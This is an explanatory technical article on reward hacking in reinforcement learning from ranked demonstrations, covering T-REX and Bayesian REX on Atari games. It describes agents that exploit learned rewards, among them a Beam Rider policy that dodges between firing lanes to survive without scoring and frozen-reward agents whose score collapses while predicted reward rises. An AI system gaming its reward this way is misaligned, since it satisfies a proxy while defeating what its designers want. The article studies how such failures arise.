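# Reward Hacking of Rewards Learned from Ranked Demonstrations

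## How a reward is learned from ranked play and then optimized

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical signal called the reward. At each step the program receives the *state* of its environment (in an Atari game, the last few frames on the screen) and takes an action, such as a joystick move. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The record of states and actions from one run of the game is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the rewards along it is its *return*. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy over millions of steps to raise its expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $\gamma$ is either 1 or slightly less, in which case later rewards get slightly less weight.

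Designers usually write the reward by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over a robot's sensors will often produce behavior that satisfies the formula but not the person. One alternative is to learn the reward from *ranked demonstrations*, which are recordings of play ordered from worst to best with no reward values attached. A neural network fitted to that order supplies a *learned reward*, which a reinforcement learner then maximizes in place of the *true reward*, the one the designer wants maximized. Atari games suit research on this because the game score can stand in for the true reward. Researchers use the score to rank the demonstrations, hide it from the learner, and check the final result against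 it. The final policy sometimes plays far better than any recording, but sometimes it engages in reward hacking, collecting a great deal of learned reward while playing badly.

### Why copying stops at the demonstrator's level

Behavioral cloning, the most direct way to use a recording of play, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, so even a perfect copy plays only as well as the demonstrator. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) state in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance.

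Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then optimizes it. Standard methods search for a reward under which the demonstrations look close to optimal, so if the demonstrator was mediocre, optimizing that reward produces roughly the same level of performance. The requirement is also very weak, because a reward of zero in every state makes any demonstration optimal.

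*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), which uses rankings to search for a reward that explains why one recording is better than another. Ranking several poor recordings gives a direction of improvement, which no single recording does, and a learner can in principle keep going in that direction past the best recording. A single ranked pair is enough to rule out the all-zero reward.

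Before T-REX, Christiano and colleagues had trained Atari agents from about 5,500 human comparisons between clips one to two seconds long, and Ibarz and colleagues had used up to 6,800 labels. In both cases, people kept providing labels while the agent trained. T-REX instead uses only 12 demonstrations, which form 66 possible pairs, all collected at the start. This saves a lot of human effort, but there are no new labels to penalize bad behavior the policy learns later.

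### T-REX step by step

The 12 demonstrations for each Atari game came from an agent that was still learning. The T-REX team trained it on the true game score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities to remove the incentive to move the policy far in a single update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). They saved the policy every 50 training updates and recorded one full episode from each save. PPO learned Seaquest so quickly that they saved every fifth update instead. On Enduro, the agent scored nothing for the first 3,000 updates, so they started saving at update 3,100.

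They then sorted the recordings by game score. The ranking in the main Atari runs therefore contained no errors, so wrong labels cannot explain a bad reward learned in those runs. Real rankings contain more errors. When the team paid crowd workers to compare the same recordings and took the majority of six votes, the result agreed with the true order for 88.1% of pairs on Breakout and only 58.6% on Enduro.

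The next step turns the order into a training signal. A network $\hat r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, takes a stack of four frames and outputs one number, the learned reward for that state. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the summed rewards of two trajectories into a probability that the second, $\tau_j$, is better than the first, $\tau_i$. Write $G_i = \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r_\theta(s)$ for the learned return of the first and $G_j$ for that of the second. Then

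$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{G_j}}{e^{G_i} + e^{G_j}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Here, equal sums give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss over the ranked pairs:

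$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$$

A pair that the network orders correctly with probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while one that it orders wrongly with the same confidence adds about 3. The task is ordinary binary classification. Fitting the reward this way requires no play in the game, whereas many inverse reinforcement learning methods repeatedly solve a reinforcement learning problem inside the fitting loop.

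Sixty-six pairs are very few for a neural network, so T-REX trains on pieces. For each game except Enduro the team sampled 6,000 pairs of clips, each between 50 and 100 observations long, with both clips in a pair the same length. A clip inherits its label from the recording it came from. The labels are therefore noisy, since a good player's dull stretch may face a weak player's best moment. (On Enduro, training on short clips produced a policy that could not score at all, and the team switched to 2,000 pairs of full trajectories, thinned out by keeping every third to sixth frame.)

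T-REX also requires the clip from the better trajectory to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than random pairing. They suggest that it helps by removing pairs that compare a late part of a bad game with an early part of a good one, and by encouraging rewards that rise as the player progresses. But because the preferred clip never starts earlier, anything on the screen that changes steadily with elapsed time helps to predict which clip is preferred, whether or not it has to do with skill.

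After training the network, the team froze it and ran PPO on its output for 50 million frames. The policy never received the game score. To avoid problems of scale, they passed each reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before giving it to PPO. Some step of this kind is hard to avoid, because comparisons between clips of equal length leave the reward's zero point undetermined. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every state changes none of the predicted probabilities. Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, instead rescaled their rewards to zero mean.

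Because the sigmoid's output is always positive, every additional step of play adds learned reward, however poor the step. Applying the sigmoid to each reward before summing can also reverse the order of the sums. For example, a two-step clip with raw rewards 6 and −2 has a larger raw total than one with 1 and 1 (4 against 2), but after the sigmoid the totals are about 1.12 and 1.46. PPO therefore maximizes a function that is close, but not identical, to the one trained on the rankings.

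*TROFI* (2025) applies the same loss and the same training on partial trajectories to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works from a fixed dataset.

### What a ranking leaves open

In a simple example, a maze game has a true reward of one point per coin, and three recordings, A, B and C, are ranked from worst to best. Better players pick up more coins and also pass through more doorways, because they get further into the maze. The table lists three candidate rewards and two kinds of play that nobody recorded.

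| Play | Coins | Doorways | 1 per coin | 0.1 per doorway | 0.5 per doorway, minus 1 per coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst recording) | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C (best recording) | 9 | 30 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| D: back and forth through one doorway | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| E: expert play | 20 | 30 | 20 | 3 | −5 |

All three rewards rank A below B and B below C, so the ranking cannot distinguish them, even though the third penalizes the player for every coin. They differ on nearly everything outside the recordings. An agent that maximizes either doorway reward can score well by finding D, and the third reward ranks the expert below the worst recording.

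How much an additional comparison helps depends on what it compares. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, so each ranked pair cuts the space of possible weights in two and eliminates one side. They prove that random cuts shrink the space exponentially, so $\log_2\left(1/(1-x/100)\right)$ cuts are enough to remove $x$ percent of it, or seven cuts for 99%. They add that random cuts are infeasible in practice, and the maze shows why this matters. "B beats A" eliminates half of the directions that the two weights could take. "C beats B" eliminates only about another 1.4%, because C improves on B in nearly the same way that B improved on A. "C beats A" follows from the other two and eliminates nothing.

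The count of 66 pairs in T-REX overstates how much information the ranking provides, for the same reason. For whole trajectories, 11 inequalities between neighbors in the ranking imply all the rest. The clips add finer constraints, but they come from the same 12 recordings, and successive snapshots of one learning agent probably improve in many respects at once. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data, and its analysis includes comparisons between trajectories. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, as adding a constant to every reward often is, but the ambiguity in the maze example is not.

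### Two tests of extrapolation

Extrapolation here means using the learned reward on behavior outside the demonstration range, which is the span of situations and returns that the recordings cover. People test extrapolation in two ways, and a reward can pass one test and fail the other.

The first test measures how well the learned reward predicts the true return of trajectories much better than the best demonstration. It plots each trajectory's learned return against its true return. Brown and colleagues published such plots for every T-REX game. If the two returns rise together, the learned reward can be used to identify better play that came from another source.

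The second test is to train a new policy on the learned reward and then measure its true score. This test is harder because training moves the policy toward whichever states earn the highest predictions, and a state can earn a high prediction because play there is good or because the network is wrong about it. In the maze, the coin reward and the 0.1-per-doorway reward would both look reasonable on a plot of ordinary players of increasing skill, and D turns up only when something searches for it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes the same problem in T-REX as covariate shift, in which optimizing a fixed reward can lead the agent to states absent from the demonstrations.

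A theorem in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning* shows how much the second test demands. Write the true reward as $R^*$, the learned reward as $\hat R$, and their difference in state $s$ as $\epsilon(s)$. The policy $\hat\pi$ trained on $\hat R$ is certain to beat the average demonstration if

$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

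The left side is the gap between optimal play and the demonstrator's average recording. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy's visits to the features differ from the optimal policy's. The last term contains the *largest* error in any state, including states that no recording reached, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it multiplies that error by 200. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a reward that violates it may still work, as T-REX often did. But a good fit on the demonstrations, or on someone else's expert play, does not limit the largest error.

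An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues separates the two tests. On Montezuma's Revenge, a reward model trained on synthetic labels (comparisons computed from the game score) tracked the true reward reasonably well on play by the agent trained alongside it. Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from their successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. On Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and predicted reward rose steeply while the score collapsed. As long as new labels kept coming, annotators could penalize an exploit once it appeared in the agent's play. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model as a contrast to their own method, but T-REX always trains its agent on a frozen reward model.

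Passing the second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only one policy from one training run. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) calls this procedure the rollout method and warns that it can give false positives, because many rewards induce the desired behavior in a given environment but only a small subset match what the user wants. For example, T-REX's learned reward for Q\*bert predicted returns poorly, yet the policy trained on it far outscored the demonstrations.

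### Reward hacking and a learner that simply failed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance under the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is very strong, because over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that order policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, but it remains to be tested whether a given optimizer, in a given game, reaches the policies where the two rewards disagree.

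Calling a policy's true performance "poor" requires a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the optimized policy with a base policy and counts it as hacking when the optimized policy has the lower true reward. For ranked demonstrations, the natural comparison is with the recordings, and the working definition of hacking is behavior that earns high learned reward and low true reward. If a policy scores badly on the game and also earns little learned reward, the reinforcement learner has failed to optimize the reward, perhaps because the game is hard to explore or the training run was too short. This is not hacking, and the learned reward may be sound.

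The two failures look the same from the game score alone. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) makes the same point about rollouts in general. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) describes a simple check, using the example of a helicopter that lands worse under computer control than under a human pilot. The check compares the total reward of the learner's trajectory with that of a trajectory known to be better. If the better trajectory has the higher total, the problem is that the reinforcement learner failed to find it. If its total is equal or lower, the problem is the reward function, and more training would not help.

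When a trained policy plays worse than the best demonstration, comparing their returns under the learned reward helps show whether the reward is wrong or the policy failed to optimize it. Ranked demonstrations make this check easy because the better trajectory is already in the training set. T-REX scored zero on Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235 points. Brown and colleagues plausibly attribute this to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity, but a zero could result from either a wrong reward or failed optimization, and telling them apart requires this comparison.

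## Exploits found in Atari runs

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. Its policies outscored the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. The last column of the table summarizes the team's plots of learned return against true return.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX policy | Learned return against true return |
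|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686.0 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | accurate |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | accurate |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 586.8 | accurate |
| Hero | 6,742.0 | 13,235 | 0 | weaker correlation |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | weaker correlation |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | weaker correlation |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 747.3 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | accurate |

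Each T-REX score is the average over 30 games played by the policy from the best of three training runs. The team blanked out the on-screen score and number of lives in the reward network's input frames, so no policy could earn learned reward by changing those displays.

### Pong, Hero and Q\*bert

In Pong the first player to 21 points wins, and the game score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The T-REX policy lost by two points on average, while the best demonstration lost by six. Brown and colleagues report that T-REX overfit to the weak demonstrations and came to favor longer games without a significant win or loss. They give no game lengths, so the remark may describe the learned reward, the trained policy or both.

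Pong's scoring rules could explain this. Each rally produces one point, so a 21 to 0 loss lasts 21 rallies and a 21 to 15 loss lasts 36. All the demonstrations were losses, and better players lose in longer games. Game length peaks at 41 rallies, when the score is 21 to 20, and falls again as a player starts to win clearly. Longer games therefore indicate more skill within the range of the demonstrations, but game length is misleading beyond it. A policy that prolonged games would finish close to an even score, as this one did, although a mixture of clear wins and clear losses could give the same average. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained with continuing feedback won by about 19 points.

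T-REX scored 0 on Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. Brown and colleagues do not report the policy's learned return on Hero, so this score cannot count as an exploit. T-REX also did poorly on two other games when trained on novice human demonstrations. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and 550.7 on Ms Pacman, where the best human scored 1,360. Brown and colleagues point out that all three games combine maze navigation with several competing objectives.

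In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies, including a snake called Coily, chase it. The PPO policy learned to score repeatedly by luring Coily into jumping off the edge, which none of the demonstrations show. It scored 32,345.8, about 40 times the best demonstration. Ibarz and colleagues list 21,800 for an agent that learned from expert demonstrations and the true score. The trick exploits the rules of the game, but it raises the true reward, so it does not meet the working definition of reward hacking.

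The Q\*bert score is still poor evidence that T-REX recovered a good reward for the game. When the team replaced the correct ranking with crowd workers' judgments, which matched the true order for 75.9% of pairs, the score rose to 66,082. If the score depended mainly on how well the reward captured the ranking, the added errors should have lowered it. The trick of getting rid of Coily also removes a threat to the player, so a reward for staying alive might favor it whether or not that reward tracks points. Nobody appears to have tested that explanation.

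### Whose play the extrapolation plots contain

In five games, learned and true return rose together well beyond the best demonstration. What this shows depends on which policies produced the better play. The T-REX paper says the trajectories vary in quality and some are much better than any demonstration, but it does not name the policies that produced them for Atari. They most likely came from later checkpoints of the PPO agent that produced the demonstrations.

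If so, the plots show only that the learned reward can rank the play of agents that were learning to score. As these agents improve, they also dodge better, survive longer and reach later screens, and a reward that tracked any of these would produce a rising line. The plots for those five games therefore show only that the learned reward passes the first test of extrapolation, predicting the returns of better play from another source. The final T-REX scores are the evidence for the second test, optimizing the learned reward.

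A follow-up paper, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), introduced Bayesian REX, which samples many reward functions consistent with the rankings instead of fitting one. The team used the same 12 demonstrations per game. Bayesian REX predicts a policy's mean return by averaging its learned return over the sampled rewards. To check these predictions, the team trained PPO on the true score and saved four policies, A to D, after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates (later for Enduro).

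In Beam Rider, a shooting game in which enemies fire down fixed lanes at the player's ship, the predicted returns ranked policies A to D in the same order as their true scores. The true scores were 480.6, 703.4, 1,828.5 and 2,586.7, and the mean predicted returns were 17.1, 22.7, 45.5 and 57.6. But the average length of a game also rose, from about 1,373 steps for A to 2,965 for D, so the results for these four policies don't show whether the predictions track points, survival time or both.

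### A hand-written policy that does nothing

The Bayesian REX team wrote a No-Op policy by hand, which does nothing at every step. In Beam Rider, the idle ship scores nothing but survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The policy's mean predicted return was 102.5, well above policy D's 57.6.

The table compares No-Op with policy D in all five games of the study. The per-step columns show each mean predicted return divided by the average number of steps. No-Op scored 0 in every game.

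| Game | D: predicted return | D: steps | D: per step | No-Op: predicted return | No-Op: steps | No-Op: per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 2,965 | 0.019 | 102.5 | 99,994 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 1,021 | 0.014 | 41.2 | 7,000 | 0.006 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 2,265 | 0.025 | 2,471.6 | 99,994 | 0.025 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 848 | 0.177 | 18.8 | 504 | 0.037 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 3,888 | 0.135 | 245.9 | 3,322 | 0.074 |

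No-Op gets a higher prediction than policy D in exactly the three games where it lasts longer. In Breakout, one of the three, No-Op cannot lose the ball because it never releases it. In Space Invaders the aliens' lasers hit the idle player early, and in Enduro the car crawls along the track and loses the race. No-Op correctly gets the lowest prediction in both games.

These numbers show that the learned reward overrates one policy. They do not show that training leads there. When the team trained PPO on the mean of the sampled rewards, the resulting policies beat the best demonstration in all five games. (A pessimistic estimate from the same samples does flag No-Op as risky on Beam Rider, though not on Seaquest.)

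### Why the learned rewards favor survival

The bias comes from the constant that equal-length comparisons leave undetermined. Take a learned reward $\hat r(s)$ and add the same constant $c$ to it in every state. A clip of $L$ steps with learned return $G$ now has return $G + cL$. For two clips of equal length, the predicted probability that the second is better becomes

$$\frac{e^{G_j + cL}}{e^{G_i + cL} + e^{G_j + cL}} = \frac{e^{G_j}}{e^{G_i} + e^{G_j}}$$

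because the factor $e^{cL}$ cancels. Complete games, however, differ in length. A game of $T$ steps has return $G + cT$, and a larger $c$ favors whichever policy survives longer. Suppose that a skilled policy earns $G_1$ over $T_1$ steps and an idle one earns $G_2$ over a longer game of $T_2$ steps. The idle policy comes out ahead as soon as

$$c > \frac{G_1 - G_2}{T_2 - T_1}$$

In Beam Rider, a small constant added to the per-step reward can change which policy ranks higher. The learned reward per step is about 0.001 for doing nothing (No-Op) and 0.019 for policy D's play, but No-Op gets the larger total because it lasts about 34 times as long. Subtracting 0.0005 from every step would lower No-Op's return to about 52.5 and policy D's to about 56.1, which puts them in the right order. This change would not affect the fit on equal-length clips.

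Bayesian REX fits its sampled rewards to whole demonstrations, which differ in length, and there the constant no longer cancels. The log-odds that trajectory $j$ beats trajectory $i$ become

$$(G_j - G_i) + c\,(T_j - T_i)$$

If the better player usually lasts longer, a positive $c$ improves the fit. On Beam Rider, policy D lasts about 1,592 steps longer than policy A, so a reward of 0.002 per step that ignored the screen would predict with 96% confidence that D is better. Training on whole trajectories therefore favors a reward for survival, whereas training on equal-length clips only allows one.

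The appendix on Bayesian REX states that the ranking likelihood is invariant to affine transformations (rescaling and shifting) of the reward. That holds for a constant added to each trajectory's total, but not for one added to every step when trajectories differ in length. The team also excluded every reward that gave the worst demonstration a negative return. This rule was meant to help the policy learn, but it removes rewards that heavily penalize each step, so it also favors rewards that encourage longer play.

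The problem is worse in Seaquest than in Beam Rider. The learned reward gives policies A, B, C and D between 0.0225 and 0.025 per step, and gives No-Op 0.025, so the mean predicted return is close to a count of the steps played. It correctly ranks policies A and B below C and D because A and B die sooner. Subtracting a constant would not fix this reward, because little would remain.

However, PPO discounts later rewards, so it does not maximize the plain totals in the table. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a steady reward of $x$ per step is worth at most $x/(1-\gamma) = 100x$, however long the game lasts. On Beam Rider, doing nothing is therefore worth about 0.1 and policy D's play about 1.9, which may be why PPO's policies did not stop playing. On Seaquest, both are worth about 2.5.

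T-REX's sigmoid instead strengthens the bias toward staying alive. As a rough illustration, passing the Beam Rider rates for doing nothing and for good play through a sigmoid gives 0.5003 and 0.5049, so doing nothing would earn 99% as much reward per step. T-REX's networks have their own scale, so the true ratio may be quite different. But whenever the raw rewards are close to zero, the sigmoid makes staying alive worth far more than playing well.

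The Bayesian REX team also tested the effect of length using recordings of one of the researchers playing Space Invaders in several styles. In one, the player hid behind a barrier without shooting and survived 938 steps for a score of 0. In another, the player shot only the aliens in two columns and scored 315 in 728 steps. The mean predicted return was 83.0 for hiding and 56.2 for shooting. After the team cut every recording to its first 600 steps, hiding fell to 32.4 and shooting to 34.6, and the three highest-scoring styles had the three highest predicted returns. The derivation predicts this kind of correction because the constant cancels when lengths are equal. The margin was small, though, and firing at the player's own shelters, which scored 80, still had a predicted return of 33.0.

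A bias toward survival can also help, since many Atari games award more points to players who last longer. On Beam Rider, a policy trained on the mean Bayesian REX reward scored 5,736.8 in games of about 9,496 steps, or 0.60 points per step. Policy D scored faster, at 0.87 points per step, but its total was lower because its games were less than a third as long.

A later paper, *SPLASH!* (2025), describes a method for learning rewards from ranked play in long adversarial tasks, such as a capture-the-flag game between teams. The method generates runs in which the agents do nothing and ranks them below even the noisiest play, so that the learned reward favors acting. The paper's plots of predicted against true return also divide by trajectory length, but this doesn't change the reward, so a reinforcement learner that maximizes the undivided sum can still gain by surviving.

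### A survival exploit that training did find

Reinforcement learning has also found an exploit of this kind on its own. Brown and colleagues trained a Beam Rider policy on an early version of Bayesian REX, before they had added all of the extra training tasks for the network's features. The policy learned to alternate between pressing left and right, which kept the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. It survived for a very long time but barely scored, earning 2.2 points in the first 2,000 steps of play, compared with 2,135.2 for a policy trained on the true score.

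The team then used the final version of Bayesian REX to evaluate this policy and two others, each over 2,000 steps:

| Beam Rider policy | True score | Mean predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 |
| Trained on the final Bayesian REX reward | 649.4 | 68.1 |
| Left-right exploit from the early version | 2.2 | 28.8 |

The final version of the learned reward ranked the exploit last, as it should. But it predicted almost twice as much return for the policy trained on it as for the policy trained on the true score, which had scored more than three times as many points as the first policy. All three runs have the same length, so the constant per step cancels and survival cannot explain the gap. Something else in the learned reward favored behavior that did not produce points, and the paper does not identify it. The policy trained on the learned reward scores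 well above the demonstrations over a full game, so it is not reward hacking by that comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if PPO had begun to exploit errors in the reward.

### Frozen rewards and continued feedback

The frozen-reward runs of Ibarz and colleagues are the clearest cases of a learner exploiting a fixed reward, because the team recorded both the learned reward and the true game score throughout training. The rewards were learned from comparisons between clips, plus expert demonstrations in some runs, rather than from a ranking of 12 recordings. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. Its performance collapsed in three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, all of which the team had added because exploration in them is hard.

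They suggest that the timing of the reward is one cause. The learned reward agreed well with the true reward when summed over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. For example, a reward model might give the reward just before the player picks up a key. The total is still right over a long stretch of normal play, because the player goes on to take the key. But an agent could repeatedly approach the key and back away, collecting the learned reward each time without scoring.

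With continued feedback, the agent trained in rounds of 100,000 steps. After each round, the system labeled new pairs of clips from the latest play and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far. The score still dropped at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but these drops were temporary. The team found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards. The labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, so checking a small sample of new play was enough to prevent persistent reward hacking in these games. *Imitating the Imperfect* takes a related approach to demonstrations of mixed quality, adjusting its scoring model on data the agent collects during reinforcement learning.

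Continued feedback cannot remove an exploit that the labels reward. In Pong and Breakout, annotators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Some annotators also tried to encourage exploration by favoring clips in which the agent moved in promising directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behavior.

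In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface its submarine for air, even when the labels were computed from the game score. It scored about 500 points, while an agent trained on the true score reached 12,400. The researchers traced this to how they handled the end of a game. They replaced each ending with a penalty, so that play looked to the agent like one continuous episode. Hiding the endings removes the bonus for survival, because every policy then plays for the same length of time and a constant reward per step adds the same amount to each. But the penalty was small, and the agent gained more from the extra time it spent shooting enemies by staying underwater than it lost to the penalty.

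### What these cases can say about frequency

These cases are not a reliable guide to how often exploits occur, because the T-REX table reports the best of three runs per game, which hides runs that an exploit ruined. If an exploit spoiled each run independently with probability one third, all three runs would fail in only one game in 27 on average, and most tables of eight games would show no failure. An exploit that raises the score, like the one in Q\*bert, is more likely to appear in the table. It is also easier to notice, because people are likely to look closely at a score 40 times that of the best demonstration. Modest successes such as Seaquest do not get that attention, and the T-REX paper describes the trained Atari policies' behavior only where the plots looked weak.

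The fraction of games with exploits depends on which games were tested. Bayesian REX used only the five games in which T-REX's plots had looked accurate. It left out Pong, Hero and Q\*bert, where the learned reward was already in doubt. Ibarz and colleagues found exploits in three of the nine games they tested with frozen rewards, and those were the three they had chosen for difficulty. They also froze only one reward model per game, from the best run, and plotted the return curves for a single training run.

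It is even harder to tell how common the left-right policy was. The Bayesian REX paper mentions in an appendix that an abandoned version produced it, but doesn't report how many policies the team had trained or how many behaved this way. Researchers usually fix such a failure and publish the repaired method, so the papers probably understate how often exploits occur during development. But a reader who sees only the memorable cases may overestimate how often a finished method fails.

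Independent reruns of the original T-REX Atari experiments would be more informative than further anecdotes, but none seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The published evidence on how T-REX policies behave in these games still comes from the original runs and the Bayesian REX follow-up. Recent work seems to use T-REX mostly as a baseline. For example, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) compares its method with unaltered T-REX and with a variant whose reward is a weighted sum of predefined features.

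## What the reward networks look at, and what masking changes

Researchers can also inspect a learned reward directly, before they train any policy on it. The usual tool is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen that shows which regions affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a version for game-playing policies. It blurs one small region of the screen at a time and records how much the policy's output changes. The same procedure works on a reward network. If $s$ is a stack of frames and $s_x$ is the same stack with the region around point $x$ altered, the map plots

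$$S(x) = \left|\hat r(s) - \hat r(s_x)\right|$$

Brown and colleagues examined the T-REX networks this way, using a patch instead of a blur. They covered a 3-by-3-pixel square with the game's background color, recorded the change in predicted reward, moved the square by one pixel, and repeated this across all four frames. This takes about 6,700 measurements per 84-by-84-pixel frame.

The method has two limitations. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the map does not show whether an object raises or lowers the reward. Masking an empty region with the background color changes nothing, so the region always gets a value of zero, even if the reward is high because the region is empty.

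### The score display as a shortcut

Michaud, Gleave and Russell, in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained one reward network for Breakout and one for Seaquest. They used regression to train each network to predict the true reward for every step of an expert policy's play (1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise), instead of training on rankings. These rewards provide far more information than a ranking, so one would expect the networks to be more accurate than T-REX's.

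In Breakout, blurring the ball had the most consistent effect on the predicted reward, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball reaches the bricks. In Seaquest, blurring the score display had the most consistent effect. The researchers traced the difference to timing. Breakout updates its display one step after the reward arrives, so the display doesn't help predict the current step's reward. Seaquest updates it immediately, so a network can predict the reward by detecting whether the score's pixels changed, without reading the digits.

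They tested this explanation by removing the score from both games and running the same networks on the altered screens. The Breakout network still output 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. They then trained PPO policies for 10 million steps on the learned rewards, with and without the display, and on the true reward for comparison:

| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
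|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

On Seaquest, removing the display cut the learned-reward policy's score by 24% and the score of the policy trained on the true reward by 47%. The true reward does not depend on the display, so the table does not show that the noisier reward made the learned-reward policy worse. The table gives one figure per condition with no measure of spread, and chance variation between training runs could account for much of the difference. The policies may also have used the display themselves.

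This result shows that a network will use the score display if that helps to predict the labels, which should also be true for rewards learned from rankings. The harmless outcome in Breakout probably does not carry over. Regression penalizes a reward that arrives one step late, but a ranking only constrains the total reward over a clip of 50 to 100 observations, so a delay of one step makes almost no difference. The useful cue would also be different, because in T-REX's training pairs the preferred clip comes from a better player and starts no earlier than the other clip, so its displayed score is usually higher. A network could rank most pairs correctly by giving each frame a reward that grows with the displayed score.

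A policy could exploit such a reward without tampering with the display. Suppose the learned reward at each step equals the displayed score. A player who quickly reaches 500 points and then hides for 2,000 steps collects about 1,000,000 in learned reward. A player who climbs steadily to 1,500 points over 1,000 steps and then dies collects about 750,000, despite scoring three times as much.

### What affected the T-REX rewards

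For each game, Brown and colleagues searched the trajectories in their extrapolation plots for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward, and made saliency maps for both. The table describes the frames with the highest predicted reward.

| Game | What the frames show | Regions that affected the reward most |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | a shot destroys an enemy ship | oncoming enemies and the shot |
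| Breakout | many bricks are gone and the ball is about to hit another | remaining bricks, then ball and paddle |
| Enduro | the player's car passes another | player's car and sides of the road, then the other car and the odometer |
| Hero | hard to interpret | player's character and the shape of the maze |
| Pong | not described | ball, then paddles |
| Q\*bert | second level, where the cubes turn from yellow to blue | various cubes, with no clear meaning |
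| Seaquest | the submarine is in a fairly safe area | nearby enemies and the submarine |
| Space Invaders | all aliens are gone and the barriers are intact | barriers, but not the player's ship |

Brown and colleagues take the maps as a sign that the networks learned relevant features. The lowest-reward frames in several games support this. In Beam Rider, the frame shows an enemy shot destroying the player's ship, and in Hero, it shows a bomb killing the player's character instead of breaking the wall. In Space Invaders, the game has just begun and all the aliens are alive.

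The strangest-looking map is the one for the highest reward in Space Invaders, where the reward depended on the barriers and not on the player's ship. This is probably partly due to the masking method. No demonstration cleared all the aliens, yet the network gave its highest reward to a screen without any, which suggests it had learned that fewer aliens are better. The map can't show this, because covering empty black sky with a black patch changes nothing. The barriers and the ship were among the few objects left that the patch could affect. The map still shows that the ship's position had little effect on the reward, so the reward did not reflect whether the player was in danger in that frame.

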